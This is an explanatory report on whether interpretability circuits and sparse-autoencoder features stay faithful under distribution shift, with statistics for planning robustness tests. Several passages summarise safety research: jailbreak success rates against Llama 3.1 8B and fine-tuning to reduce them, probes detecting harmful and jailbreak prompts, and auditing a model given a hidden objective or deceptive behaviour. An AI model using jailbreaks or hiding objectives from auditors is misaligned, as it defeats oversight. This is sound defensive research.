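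The tolerances are generous too. $T$ was 2 on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, and 5 on traffic signs. Raising a class's score by 2 multiplies its odds against another class by about 7.4. In the pneumonia example, the missing stamp changes the score by 1.5, so at a tolerance of 2 the lung circuit would pass even on Hospital B's X-rays. The main tests limit only how much the correct class's score can differ, so a circuit could predict a different class from the model and still pass. In a stricter test on MNIST, no class's score could differ by more than 4. Only 6% of unverified circuits passed, and the verified ones needed an average of 28 neurons.

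The definition also allows regions of other shapes, which could be more useful. Auditors at Hospital A could let the pixels in the corner of an X-ray take any value while the rest stay fixed. With a tolerance below 1.5, a successful verifier would find the X-ray without a stamp as a counterexample, showing the auditors that the circuit was missing something. This works only for shifts that people can describe in terms of pixels, and nobody has a formula for how a child's chest differs from an adult's.

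### Certificates for edits to the discovery set

*Certified Circuits* tackles the instability of repeated searches. The method adapts randomized smoothing, a technique for protecting classifiers against small changes to their inputs. In the original technique, the classifier labels many randomly altered copies of an image and the most common label wins. If it wins by a large margin, a small change to the original image can't overturn the result. The new method holds a similar vote on the components of a circuit:

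1. Delete each example from the discovery set with probability $p$.
2. Run an ordinary circuit search on the examples that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component appears.
4. Certify a component as part of the circuit if the counts show, with high confidence, that it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of such runs. Certify it as outside the circuit if it is absent from more than $\tau$ of them.
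5. Abstain on all other components, which leaves them out of the circuit.

The certificate covers any combination of up to $r$ edits to the discovery set, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example:

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down. To see where the formula comes from, suppose someone replaces $r$ examples. With probability $p^r$, the random deletion removes all the replacements, and the search then sees only original data. The edits can therefore affect at most a share $1 - p^r$ of the runs. A component that appeared in more than $\tau$ of the runs keeps its majority as long as

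$$\tau - (1 - p^r) \ge 0.5$$

and solving for $r$ gives the formula.

The main image experiments used $\tau = 0.95$ and $p = 0.6$. This gives $\log 0.55 / \log 0.6 = 1.17$, so the radius is 1. Each class had 50 images, and the certificate covers a change to one of them. About 20 of the 50 remained in a typical run.

Raising $p$ to 0.99 gives 59.5, so the radius is 59, but with 50 images per class it leaves an average of half an image per run. At that dataset size, circuits certified at radii of 11 and 59 were noticeably less accurate. With 1,000 images, about ten remained per run at the larger radius, and the certified circuits were more accurate than ordinary ones.

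The language experiments used 100 prompts per task. On the greater-than task and a harder version of IOI, the researchers set $p$ to 0.99, so an average run had one prompt. About 37% of runs would have had none, since $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. If the search returned no edges in those runs, no edge could appear in more than about 63% of runs, well below the thresholds of 85% to 95%. The published algorithm has no rule for an empty discovery set, so it is unclear how edges passed the threshold. The large radii for these two tasks, between 42 and 59, need an explanation before anyone relies on them. The standard IOI task used $p = 0.95$, which left about five prompts per run and gave a radius of 8 or 9.

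The certificate is also weaker than the theorem states. The theorem is that a certified component stays certified after any $r$ edits, but the proof establishes only that the component keeps its majority. With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p = 0.6$, replacing one image could reduce a component's share of runs from 95% to 55%. A rerun of the whole procedure would then abstain on that component, and the circuit would change.

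Even the stronger version would guarantee only structural stability. It would not limit how much the circuit's output can differ from the model's, on old inputs or new ones. For example, if a search ignored the data and always returned the same 100 neurons, all 100 would be certified.

A stable component may still be a shortcut. In circuits for digital watches, the neurons that the method abstains on tend to respond to cues such as hands and wrists, which the researchers count as spurious. Hands and wrists appear in only some photographs of watches, but the stamp appears on every X-ray from Hospital A, so the filters that detect it could easily appear in the circuit on every run and be certified. And if the model does use wrists to recognise watches, an explanation should include them.

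### What the results on shifted images show

The theorem doesn't cover transfer to new kinds of input, so the evidence for transfer is experimental. The researchers used ImageNet photographs to find circuits for 100 object classes in ResNet-101, an image classifier. They zero-ablated everything outside each circuit and measured the circuit's task accuracy on ImageNet and four other image sets.

| Test images | Full model | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
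|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, the same images used to find the circuits | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| ImageNet-A, natural photographs selected to fool classifiers | 7% | 60% | 94% |
| OOD-CV, unusual settings, poses and weather | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| ImageNet-C, blurred images | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| ImageNet-O, objects outside ImageNet's categories | 81% | 93% | 98% |

The result on ImageNet-A is less remarkable than it looks because each circuit ran only on images of its own class. The crocodile circuit, for example, ran only on images of crocodiles, so it would have scored 100% even if it answered "crocodile" to every image. The researchers don't report running a circuit on images of other classes, which would show how often it gives false positives.

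They don't report how often the circuits agree with the model either, but the two can give the same answer on at most 13% of ImageNet-A images, because the model is right on only 7% and the circuits are wrong on only 6%. Anyone who used these circuits to predict the model's behaviour would wrongly expect it to recognise almost all the photographs. The circuits may contain good crocodile detectors, but they don't explain why the model fails to recognise these crocodiles.

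The neurons that the circuits leave out probably hold the missing part of the explanation. Accuracy was highest for circuits of intermediate size and fell in larger ones, which the researchers attribute to competing or spurious features. The full model uses those features in its decisions. Removing the evidence for other classes makes "crocodile" a more likely answer, much as the ablation in the DoubleIO test removed the evidence against the right name.

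The 94% also depends on choices that a user couldn't make in advance. For each test set, the researchers report accuracy at the circuit size that scored best. With two other ways of ranking neurons, certified circuits scored only 36% and 28% on ImageNet-A. In a vision transformer, the best accuracies of certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two percentage points.

The objects in ImageNet-O belong to none of the categories the model was trained on, so no output is correct and it is unclear what accuracy means. The score presumably measures how often the output matches a category assigned to the image, even though the object doesn't belong to it. If so, this is the closest the paper comes to testing for false positives, and the certified circuits output the false category 98% of the time.

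The language results are better evidence that the circuits match the model. The researchers added distracting clauses to the prompts for GPT-2 small. On greater-than, the model and the certified circuit agreed on all 100 shifted prompts, giving the required answer each time. The circuit had about 260 edges, a fifth as many as the ordinary one. On IOI, the circuit was right on 100% of prompts and the model on 98%, but the circuit contained nearly half of all edges. On the harder version of IOI, the circuit was right on 91% and the model on 79%, so they disagreed on at least 12%. Here too, the researchers picked the settings that gave the best results on the shifted prompts.

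Certification seems to make circuits more reproducible, as intended. When the researchers repeated the search on the shifted images, certified circuits generally overlapped more with their original versions than ordinary circuits did with theirs, except on ImageNet-O. Certified circuits were also more accurate than circuits chosen by a simple majority over the same 1,000 runs, so the strict threshold improves accuracy beyond what averaging achieves.

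### Guarantees about an average

Verification covers every input in a small region. In larger models, researchers can instead estimate how well the circuit matches the model on average over realistic inputs, and calculate how far off that estimate could be. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes that researchers first state the distribution of inputs and the distribution of interventions, such as which corrupted prompts will supply the replacement values. They then certify the average of a bounded score over both distributions. If the score lies between 0 and 1 and there are 1,000 independent samples, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true average within 0.043 of the measured one, with 95% confidence.

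An interval like this is valid only if the researcher fixes the number of samples in advance. Someone who checks the score repeatedly and stops when it looks good will too often report a score that is high by chance. Asiaee's confidence sequences stay valid no matter how often the researcher checks the score.

They also allow extra sampling where the researcher suspects failures, with weights to correct for the oversampling. If a suspicious type of input makes up 5% of the stated distribution but 50% of the sample, each input of that type gets a weight of one tenth. To prevent a few samples from getting huge weights, the researcher can keep drawing some from the stated distribution. If half the samples come from it, no weight exceeds 2.

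Asiaee tried this on IOI circuits in GPT-2 small and on simplified accounts of digit classifiers, certifying some claims of high fidelity and showing that the data didn't support some apparent differences between methods. A version that adjusts for how much the scores vary was 10 to 30 times more efficient.

This is the most practical guarantee for Hospital B, which could take a random sample of its own X-rays and certify the circuit's average match on them. The guarantee would cover only the average, and it would no longer hold if the hospital's patients or scanners changed.

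### Proofs about the model itself

An earlier approach uses an explanation to prove something about the model's performance. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove statements of the form

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\left[M(x) \text{ is correct}\right] \ge B$$

where $D$ is a stated distribution of inputs and $B$ is the guaranteed accuracy.

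Researchers trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They found that the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it, then copies what it attends to. They turned this explanation into proofs of different lengths.

| Proof | What it uses | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
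|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | No explanation; it checks all 16.8 million sequences | 99.92% | About 140 trillion |
| Cubic | The division of the model into separate paths | 95.31% | About 34 million |
| Sub-cubic | More of the explanation | 70.2% | About 2 million |

The cubic proof is shorter because it checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. It then derives a bound for all other sequences from these.

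A compact proof assumes that the parts of the model the explanation doesn't cover produce whatever output would do the most damage. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. Unlike mean ablation, it can't hide the effect of something like the stamp filters. A wrong explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false.

The worst cases in a compact proof add up. Parts of a network often look like noise and have little effect in practice. But a proof has to assume that all this noise pushes towards the wrong answer at once, unless it can rule that out. One compact proof guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003%, for models that are right more than 99.9% of the time. Gross and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to compact proofs, and it would get worse with more layers.

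These proofs can limit how often a model fails under distribution shift. $D$ gives equal weight to every possible sequence, so no sequence is out-of-distribution. With a guarantee of 95.31%, the model fails on at most 4.69% of sequences. By the density-ratio bound, if no sequence is more than five times as common in use as it is under $D$, the model fails at most 23.5% of the time. This is hard to extend to real inputs. A distribution that weighted every possible image equally would consist almost entirely of static, and nobody can write down the distribution of real chest X-rays precisely enough for a proof.

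*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation, since a better explanation should give a stronger guarantee from a shorter proof. It cites later work on the method by Wu and others (2024) and Jaburi and others (2025). Grading may be the more realistic use, because a researcher could compare the guarantees from two rival circuits for a small model even if neither guarantee is strong enough to justify deployment.

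### What each guarantee covers

| Guarantee | What it holds for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Input-robust circuit | Every image within a small pixel change of the chosen images | Larger changes, other images and, in the main tests, the scores of other classes |
| Patching-robust circuit | Every replacement output that a slightly changed image could produce | How the circuit does on any image except the chosen ones |
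| Certified circuit | Every combination of up to $r$ edits to the discovery set | Whether the circuit matches the model on any input |
| Certified average match | The stated distributions of inputs and interventions, with a stated confidence | Rare failures, and inputs from any other distribution |
| Compact proof | The model's accuracy over a formally defined distribution | Which inputs the model gets wrong, and whether the circuit gives the same wrong answers |

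## Do circuits in larger models hold up outside the inputs they were found on?

There is little direct evidence that circuits found in larger models hold up on other inputs. Much recent work on these models builds circuits from learned features instead of attention heads and MLP blocks, and its best-known method explains one prompt at a time. These explanations also depend on a second network, which researchers train to find the features, and that network can fail when inputs change.

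### Why researchers build circuits from features

Heads and MLP blocks are awkward units for explaining a large model because each one does many unrelated jobs. Single neurons aren't much better, since one often responds to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to superposition, in which a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many neurons.

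Suppose a layer has only two neurons but has to represent code, French and medicine. It could give each concept its own direction, 120 degrees apart:

$$\text{code} = (1,\,0) \qquad \text{French} = (-0.5,\,0.87) \qquad \text{medicine} = (-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

The first neuron's value depends on all three concepts, so no single label fits it. But if texts usually involve only one of the concepts, we can tell which one from the two values together.

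Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), like the one researchers applied to the collapsed-lung classifier, try to recover such directions by writing an activation $x$ as

$$x = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \epsilon$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is how active the feature is, $b$ is a constant and $\epsilon$ is the error, meaning whatever the features fail to capture. Training penalises both large errors and large activity, so only a few features are active at once. Researchers call the whole set of directions a dictionary. They label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active.

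A transcoder is similar, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input, so it can replace the block, with features in place of neurons. In the cross-layer version that Ameisen and colleagues use, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

They then draw an attribution graph for a single prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible next tokens. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the value

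$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection on this prompt. The researchers hold the attention weights fixed, so the effects add up: a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes at the cost of about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains.

Ameisen and colleagues study the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, and these lead to "DAG". The word "National" has almost no effect. They suspect that it mainly changes where the attention heads attend, and their graphs don't explain how heads choose where to attend.

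### From one prompt to the next

Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP blocks of an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder to test how well features can stand in for the model's own computation. The most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. They had excluded prompts on which the model was wrong or more than 80% confident, so agreement on ordinary text may be higher. Part of the disagreement comes from a distribution shift inside the model. Once the first replaced layers make small errors, later features receive activations unlike those in the transcoder's training data, and the errors can compound.

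When they study a particular prompt, they therefore add that prompt's errors back in. The output then matches the original model's exactly, but only because these corrections guarantee it. The corrections are specific to that prompt, so reusing them on another would be like applying Hospital A's average for the stamp filters to Hospital B's X-rays.

An exact match in output doesn't establish that the mechanism is right, so Ameisen and colleagues test the mechanism separately. They strengthen or weaken a feature's direction in the original model and check whether the other features and the output change as the graph predicts. The results generally matched the graphs qualitatively, with some deviations. This is good evidence for an explanation of one past decision, but it doesn't test the explanation on a second prompt.

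When Anthropic's team applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are success cases. We can't tell from the success rate alone whether readable graphs come mostly from simple prompts. If they do, an auditor will get the least help with complicated ones.

Researchers can also look for connections that hold across prompts by studying the transcoder's weights directly. Ameisen and colleagues found the weights harder to interpret than single graphs, because many weights reflect interference between features. They were able to interpret the weights for the addition of small numbers.

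Unlike the IOI circuit, a graph doesn't have to transfer to new prompts, because researchers can draw a new graph for each one. But every graph uses the same dictionary, so the dictionary must work on new prompts.

### What a dictionary does with unfamiliar inputs

Suppose the two-neuron model also represents legal language, in the direction $(0, 1)$, but the dictionary's training data contained no legal texts. The dictionary can still describe a contract:

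$$(0,\,1) \approx 1.15 \times \text{French} + 0.58 \times \text{code}$$

The explanation is nonsense even though the error is almost zero. In a real model, part of an unfamiliar activation may end up in the error term, where researchers can at least measure it. The rest may show up as familiar features with the wrong labels.

A small reconstruction error is weak evidence that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found the right features, even on familiar data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) trained four kinds of SAE on artificial data built from known features. Three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance in the data.

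The error term can also matter a lot to a circuit. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) found circuits of features for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. Their SAEs left 1% to 15% of the variance unexplained, so they treated the errors as extra nodes. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance on new sentences, whereas a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. But when they removed the errors in the residual stream, performance collapsed. They measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards because earlier components mostly handle particular words, and they saw no reason to expect those components to work for words outside the discovery set.

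*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* offers an account of why dictionaries get worse on new inputs. On ordinary text, a model's activations vary mostly along certain directions, and a trained dictionary covers those. On other text they vary along different ones. The paper measures the mismatch as

$$\Delta = \|\Pi_{\text{new}} - \Pi_{\text{dict}}\|_F$$

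where $\Pi_{\text{new}}$ projects an activation onto the directions most used on the new text and $\Pi_{\text{dict}}$ projects it onto the dictionary's main directions. If there were only one main direction and it turned by 30 degrees, the dictionary's direction would miss $\sin^2 30° = 25\%$ of the activation's squared length. The paper proves that the extra loss from this kind of projection grows roughly with the square of $\Delta$.

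Its proposed repair rotates the dictionary towards the new directions and then refits it, without changing which features are active. This takes about 2,000 unlabelled activations from the new text, and seconds of computing. To test it, the researchers removed the 32 features that a dictionary ranked as most important and measured how far the model's score for its answer fell, on a normalised scale. A larger fall means that the features named in the explanation matter more to the model. The results for SAEs were:

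| Model | New text | Original dictionary | Adapted dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Web pages from after the model's training | 0.796 | 0.871 |
| GPT-2 small | Financial filings | 0.667 | 0.809 |
| GPT-2 small | Prompts that induce false answers | 1.134 | 1.303 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Web pages from after the model's training | 1.536 | 1.677 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Financial filings | 1.690 | 1.946 |
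| Pythia-1.4B | Prompts that induce false answers | 1.425 | 1.885 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompts that induce false answers | 0.789 | 0.794 |

Adapting the dictionary helped every time, but by less than 1% in the largest model. The shift may have done less damage there, or adaptation may work less well in a model with more dimensions. All these scores come from new text, so they don't measure how much the shift reduced faithfulness.

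The geometry isn't the whole explanation either. For a transcoder on GPT-2 small, rotating the dictionary without refitting it completely removed the mismatch, but the score fell from 0.74 to 0.44.

A stale dictionary could make a circuit's features appear to have the opposite effect. On a prompt that GPT-2 small completes with "American", the researchers took the three top features and calculated how much more they raised the scores of nationality words than those of other words. The result was −0.55 with the original dictionary, which suggests that the features push away from nationalities, and +1.39 with the adapted one. The same features were active to the same degree in both cases, yet a person reading the two explanations would draw opposite conclusions. This is only one prompt, though. Adapting the dictionary also changes the features' directions, so their old labels may no longer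 fit.

### Typos and jailbreaks

In the two-neuron example, an unfamiliar text activated two features where a familiar one would activate one. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, found a similar increase in trained models. They trained a small version of GPT-2 from scratch on simple stories with almost no typos, and trained an SAE for each of its eight layers. The model read one character at a time, so a typo couldn't change how the text split into tokens. Text with a typo in every word activated nearly 30% more features in layer 6 than the clean version, and the number of active features rose almost steadily with the share of misspelled words.

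They saw the same trend in Llama 3.1 8B, using an SAE that the company Goodfire had trained on chat conversations. The model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, also fell from 66.7% to 51.0% when 5% of the words in each question had typos.

Suresh and colleagues interpret the additional features as spurious concepts that distract the model. The features could also be the SAE's poor approximation of an activation it can't represent, as with the contract represented by features for French and code. Counting active features doesn't distinguish these interpretations. A circuit graph of a misspelled prompt would include the features either way, but under the second interpretation they would reflect the SAE more than the model.

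The researchers tried to test their interpretation by training the model. They ran almost 10,000 jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model to comply with requests it should refuse) on Llama 3.1 8B. Then they fine-tuned its earlier layers so that the features active at the end of a successful jailbreak resembled the average for unsuccessful ones. On 1,988 other prompts from the same collection, the jailbreak success rate fell from 46% to 7%, and the model's MMLU score barely dropped.

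This large effect doesn't show what caused the jailbreaks. The training target was the model's typical internal state when it refuses, and pushing the model towards that state should produce refusals whether or not extra features had been the problem. Another experiment used the same method to improve the model's answers to questions about error-filled speech transcripts. Accuracy rose by 8.9 percentage points on the transcripts and by 7.9 on the clean originals, so most of the benefit didn't depend on the shift to error-filled text.

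The more useful product for circuits may be a warning signal. Suresh and colleagues combine the SAE's error with the activity of unusual features in an "energy score":

$$F(x) = \frac{\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction, $s$ is its median error on training data, $z_i$ is the activity of feature $i$ and $p_i$ is how often that feature is active in training. A feature active 1% of the time gets a weight of about 4.6, while one active half the time gets zero.

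Users could at least take a high score as a sign that an input is unfamiliar, but the score doesn't separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs very reliably. In the small GPT-2, the average was 527.9 on clean stories and 568.7 when half the words had typos. With typos in 20% of words, many individual stories scored no higher than clean ones. The score would also miss some failures. For example, an X-ray without a stamp might activate fewer features and get an ordinary score.

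### Features against simple probes

A monitor can work without circuits or features. The usual alternative is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to decide whether something is present. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a comparison of features and linear probes under distribution shift. They had expected features to do better on new data, because a probe that used only a few meaningful features would have less chance to learn accidental patterns.

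Researchers trained probes to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. The training prompts included four jailbreaks, as well as harmless requests containing alarming text, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The new prompts came from other datasets and included two other jailbreaks, as well as other harmless tasks involving alarming text, such as repeating it in capitals.

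The linear probe was almost perfect on both familiar and new prompts, with an AUC above 0.999 on the new ones. Single-feature probes couldn't fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Sam Marks, the first author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, objects that this experiment doesn't test how well SAEs decompose activations. He thinks even a perfect dictionary might not help, because a classifier that depends on a few sensible concepts won't necessarily generalise better. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replies that a small gap would have been fine, but one this wide suggests that the SAEs failed to find the right concepts.

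Another of the team's results avoids Marks's objection. They trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation, which let the probes use every feature at once. These probes performed worse than probes on the original activations by 0.0018 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on new ones, about 27 times as much. The information in the error term therefore made little difference until the inputs changed. This is probably the clearest evidence that a dictionary can look complete in testing but lose important information in use, though it concerns only one model and one concept.

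*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary probes in four kinds of difficult conditions, and the ordinary probes did better on average in each. Simple probes therefore currently look like the better choice for monitoring something people can already define and label. OpenAI's activation classifiers are closer to these probes than to circuits. However, a probe provides a classification without an explanation, and two unseen jailbreaks are a small sample of what users might try.

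### Removing a bias without examples that reveal it

Marks thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features to choose which ones a classifier may rely on. Marks and colleagues had done this with a method called SHIFT. Their work is the strongest case so far of a feature circuit that helped under distribution shift.

The experiment used a classifier that distinguishes professors from nurses based on short professional biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier could get every training example right from gender alone, and no labelled example would reveal this. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, so half of it came from groups absent from training.

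SHIFT has four steps:

1. Find the circuit of features that accounts for the classifier's accuracy on the training data. Here it had 67 features.
2. Have a person inspect each feature, using general text on which it is active and the words it promotes, and judge whether it is relevant to the task. Marks and colleagues rejected 55, such as features that promote words associated with women.
3. Ablate the rejected features.
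4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same biased data with those features still disabled.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Correct in the worst group | Answer matches gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% | 87.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% | 52.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 49.4% |

The predictions of a classifier that ignored gender would match gender about 50% of the time. The method never used balanced data, but after retraining, the repaired classifier did almost as well as one trained on such data. The researchers also used the balanced labels to pick the 55 features most responsible for predicting gender. This gave the same overall accuracy but only 62.9% accuracy in the worst group, so choosing features by human judgement worked at least as well.

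The circuit was found on male professors and female nurses, and the repair then had to work for female professors and male nurses, so this is a test under shift. It tests whether the features that carry gender information still do so in the new groups, which someone repairing a fault needs to know. Whether the 67 features would reproduce the original classifier's answers on those groups remains untested.

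The main criticism is that the task was too easy. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a forum post, reports 85.6% accuracy from ablating only the ten rejected features nearest the model's input, which respond to individual words. It also reports that a simpler method, deleting words like "she" and "Mr" from the biographies before training, gave 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% in the worst group without an SAE.

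The comparison is slightly uneven because the 93.7% is for a classifier built on an earlier layer. On the layer that Marks and colleagues used, deleting words gave 86.5%, slightly below SHIFT. But the post is right that the experiment can't show whether SHIFT would handle a bias that isn't tied to particular words. Marks says the result makes him less confident about harder cases. He still thinks SHIFT is one of the few methods that address the problem of removing a known bias when no labelled data separates it from the real task.

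Chest X-rays would be a harder case, and Marks and colleagues cite the pneumonia study as an example of the problem. Cropping out the stamp would be like deleting "she", but nobody could crop out all the other clues to the hospital system, so someone would have to find the features that carry them. SHIFT might help if the dictionary contained those features and people could recognise them. Pythia-70M is also tiny by current standards. The forum post mentions promising follow-up studies on more complex datasets but describes their settings as fairly artificial. According to the post, no known work had separated concepts important for safety, such as giving a correct answer and giving one the user wants to hear.

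### Looking for problems before deployment

Features have been more useful for finding faults. While preparing their comparison, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks, and only the harmless dataset contained questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before training the probes, which probably helped the linear probe achieve its near-perfect result.

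Simpler tools can often do this too. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar accidental patterns without SAEs. Marks reports the same for an auditing game he ran with others, in which researchers investigated a model that colleagues had given a hidden objective. Searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to using features, and it doesn't require access to the model's internals.

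When developers use features to audit a model before deployment, the results are harder to interpret if they find nothing. If a deception feature stays inactive on the auditors' prompts, the model may not be deceiving anyone, or the dictionary may have no feature for the kind of deception involved. A dictionary trained mainly on ordinary conversations could easily lack one. The relevant activity would then be in the error term, and the auditors couldn't trace its source because error nodes in an attribution graph have no incoming edges.

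## What evidence would show that a circuit is robust enough for a given use?

Evidence that a circuit is robust enough for a given use should come from testing it on the kinds of input that use will involve, under rules fixed before anyone sees the results. It should also include a plan for detecting when those inputs change. Asiaee recommends stating the inputs and interventions in advance, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso recommend reporting the worst mismatches between the circuit and the full model, and Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the search for the circuit. The combination of these parts and the pass marks below are this report's synthesis, not an agreed standard.

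### Before the test

Anyone who wants to rely on a circuit should start with a claim that a test could refute, such as that the lung circuit's score is within 0.5 of the full model's for at least 99.9% of patients at Hospital B. "The model looks at the lungs" is too vague to test. The scores are log-odds, so a gap of 0.5 changes the predicted odds of pneumonia by a factor of about 1.6. The missing stamp causes a gap of 1.5, which exceeds this limit. The claim should also name the decision that depends on it, such as letting radiologists use the explanation when they consider overruling the model.

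The next step is to list the expected shifts. Companies that follow the European aviation guidance already define the range of conditions in which a system is meant to work. Hospital B could similarly specify, for example, patients aged 1 to 95, three named scanners and a pneumonia rate between 1% and 10%. Anything outside those limits counts as untested.

The company should also choose the ablation, the measure of mismatch, the tolerance and the number of inputs before the test. Otherwise it can try several versions and report the best, as *Certified Circuits* did with circuit size.

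*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) handles a similar problem more openly. It studies monitors that read the activations of OpenVLA, a robot-control model, to predict when the robot will fail. The researchers had no documented rule for choosing the three layers they kept from exploratory runs, so they report all three. They also fitted the monitors on images with a black rectangle over part of the scene, then applied them unchanged to displaced and recoloured images. A circuit test should likewise keep everything fixed when the inputs change, including the averages used for mean ablation.

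### Who should choose the test inputs?

People who find a circuit tend to test it on shifts they have already thought of. Someone else should therefore choose at least some of the test inputs and keep them secret until the circuit is final. Aviation similarly requires someone other than the developer to verify its most critical software.

Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, propose a competition that works this way. Entrants receive an olympiad-level maths problem, a model that solves it and a type of change to the problem. They must judge whether the model would still solve most of the changed versions. Mathematicians rewrite each problem as a template, so the organisers can generate any number of versions with known answers. The 30 test problems stay on the organisers' servers. Entrants can see examples of the changes beforehand, so the changes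 in the test are less unexpected than those in real use would be.

For the pneumonia model, the company could let Hospital B's radiologists choose the test X-rays. They know which patients and machines produce difficult images, and they have no stake in whether the circuit passes.

### How many inputs are enough?

Suppose a circuit fails, meaning that its score is outside the tolerance, on a share $p$ of inputs. The probability that $n$ independent inputs include no failures is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a failure rate of $p$ or more with 95% confidence, this probability has to be at most 5%, which gives

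$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

| Failure rate to rule out | Inputs needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |

Testing $n$ inputs without a failure rules out failure rates above approximately $3/n$. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's percentile formula also gives 59 inputs for the 95th percentile, because with so few inputs their upper bound is the largest mismatch in the sample.

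A test that allows no failures will often reject a good circuit. A circuit that fails on 0.05% of inputs, half the 0.1% target, has only a 22% chance of passing a test of 2,995 inputs. To pass 95% of the time, its true failure rate would have to be about 0.0017%. The company can instead allow one failure in a test of about 4,740 inputs, or two in a test of about 6,300. It has to choose the plan beforehand, because adding inputs after each failure until the result is acceptable would invalidate the confidence level.

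Seven or more failures in 2,995 inputs would be good evidence that the true failure rate is above 0.1%. One to six failures would not settle whether the rate is above or below 0.1%.

Processing 2,995 X-rays is easy because comparing a circuit with its model doesn't require anyone to diagnose the patients. But a hospital that takes 100,000 X-rays a year would need 30 years to collect three million. Aviation has the same problem on a larger scale, because regulators expect catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. No test programme could demonstrate a rate that low, so manufacturers also rely on redundancy, analysis of each part and service records. Circuit explanations don't yet have comparable analysis or records to support a claim of one failure in a million.

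The inputs also have to be independent. If 3,000 X-rays come from 1,000 patients, a cautious count is 1,000 inputs, which rules out only rates above 0.3%. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* notes that steps from a single robot run also resemble each other, and recommends resampling whole runs instead of individual steps.

Like the percentile bound, the result holds only for the distribution the sample came from. Even a sample from Hospital B may not represent the flu season if the company collects it in summer. To make the same claim for each of five groups of patients, the company would need 2,995 X-rays from each group. With five separate claims at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 25%. Raising the confidence for each claim to 99% lowers that maximum to 5% but requires 4,603 X-rays per group, or about 23,000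 in all.

Since none of this limits how badly the circuit fails, the company should also publish the largest gaps and describe the inputs that caused them.

### Testing the explanation as well as the match

A circuit may match the model's scores even if the explanation of how the model produces them is wrong. One way to check is to repeat the circuit search on resampled data and test any different circuits it finds on the new inputs.

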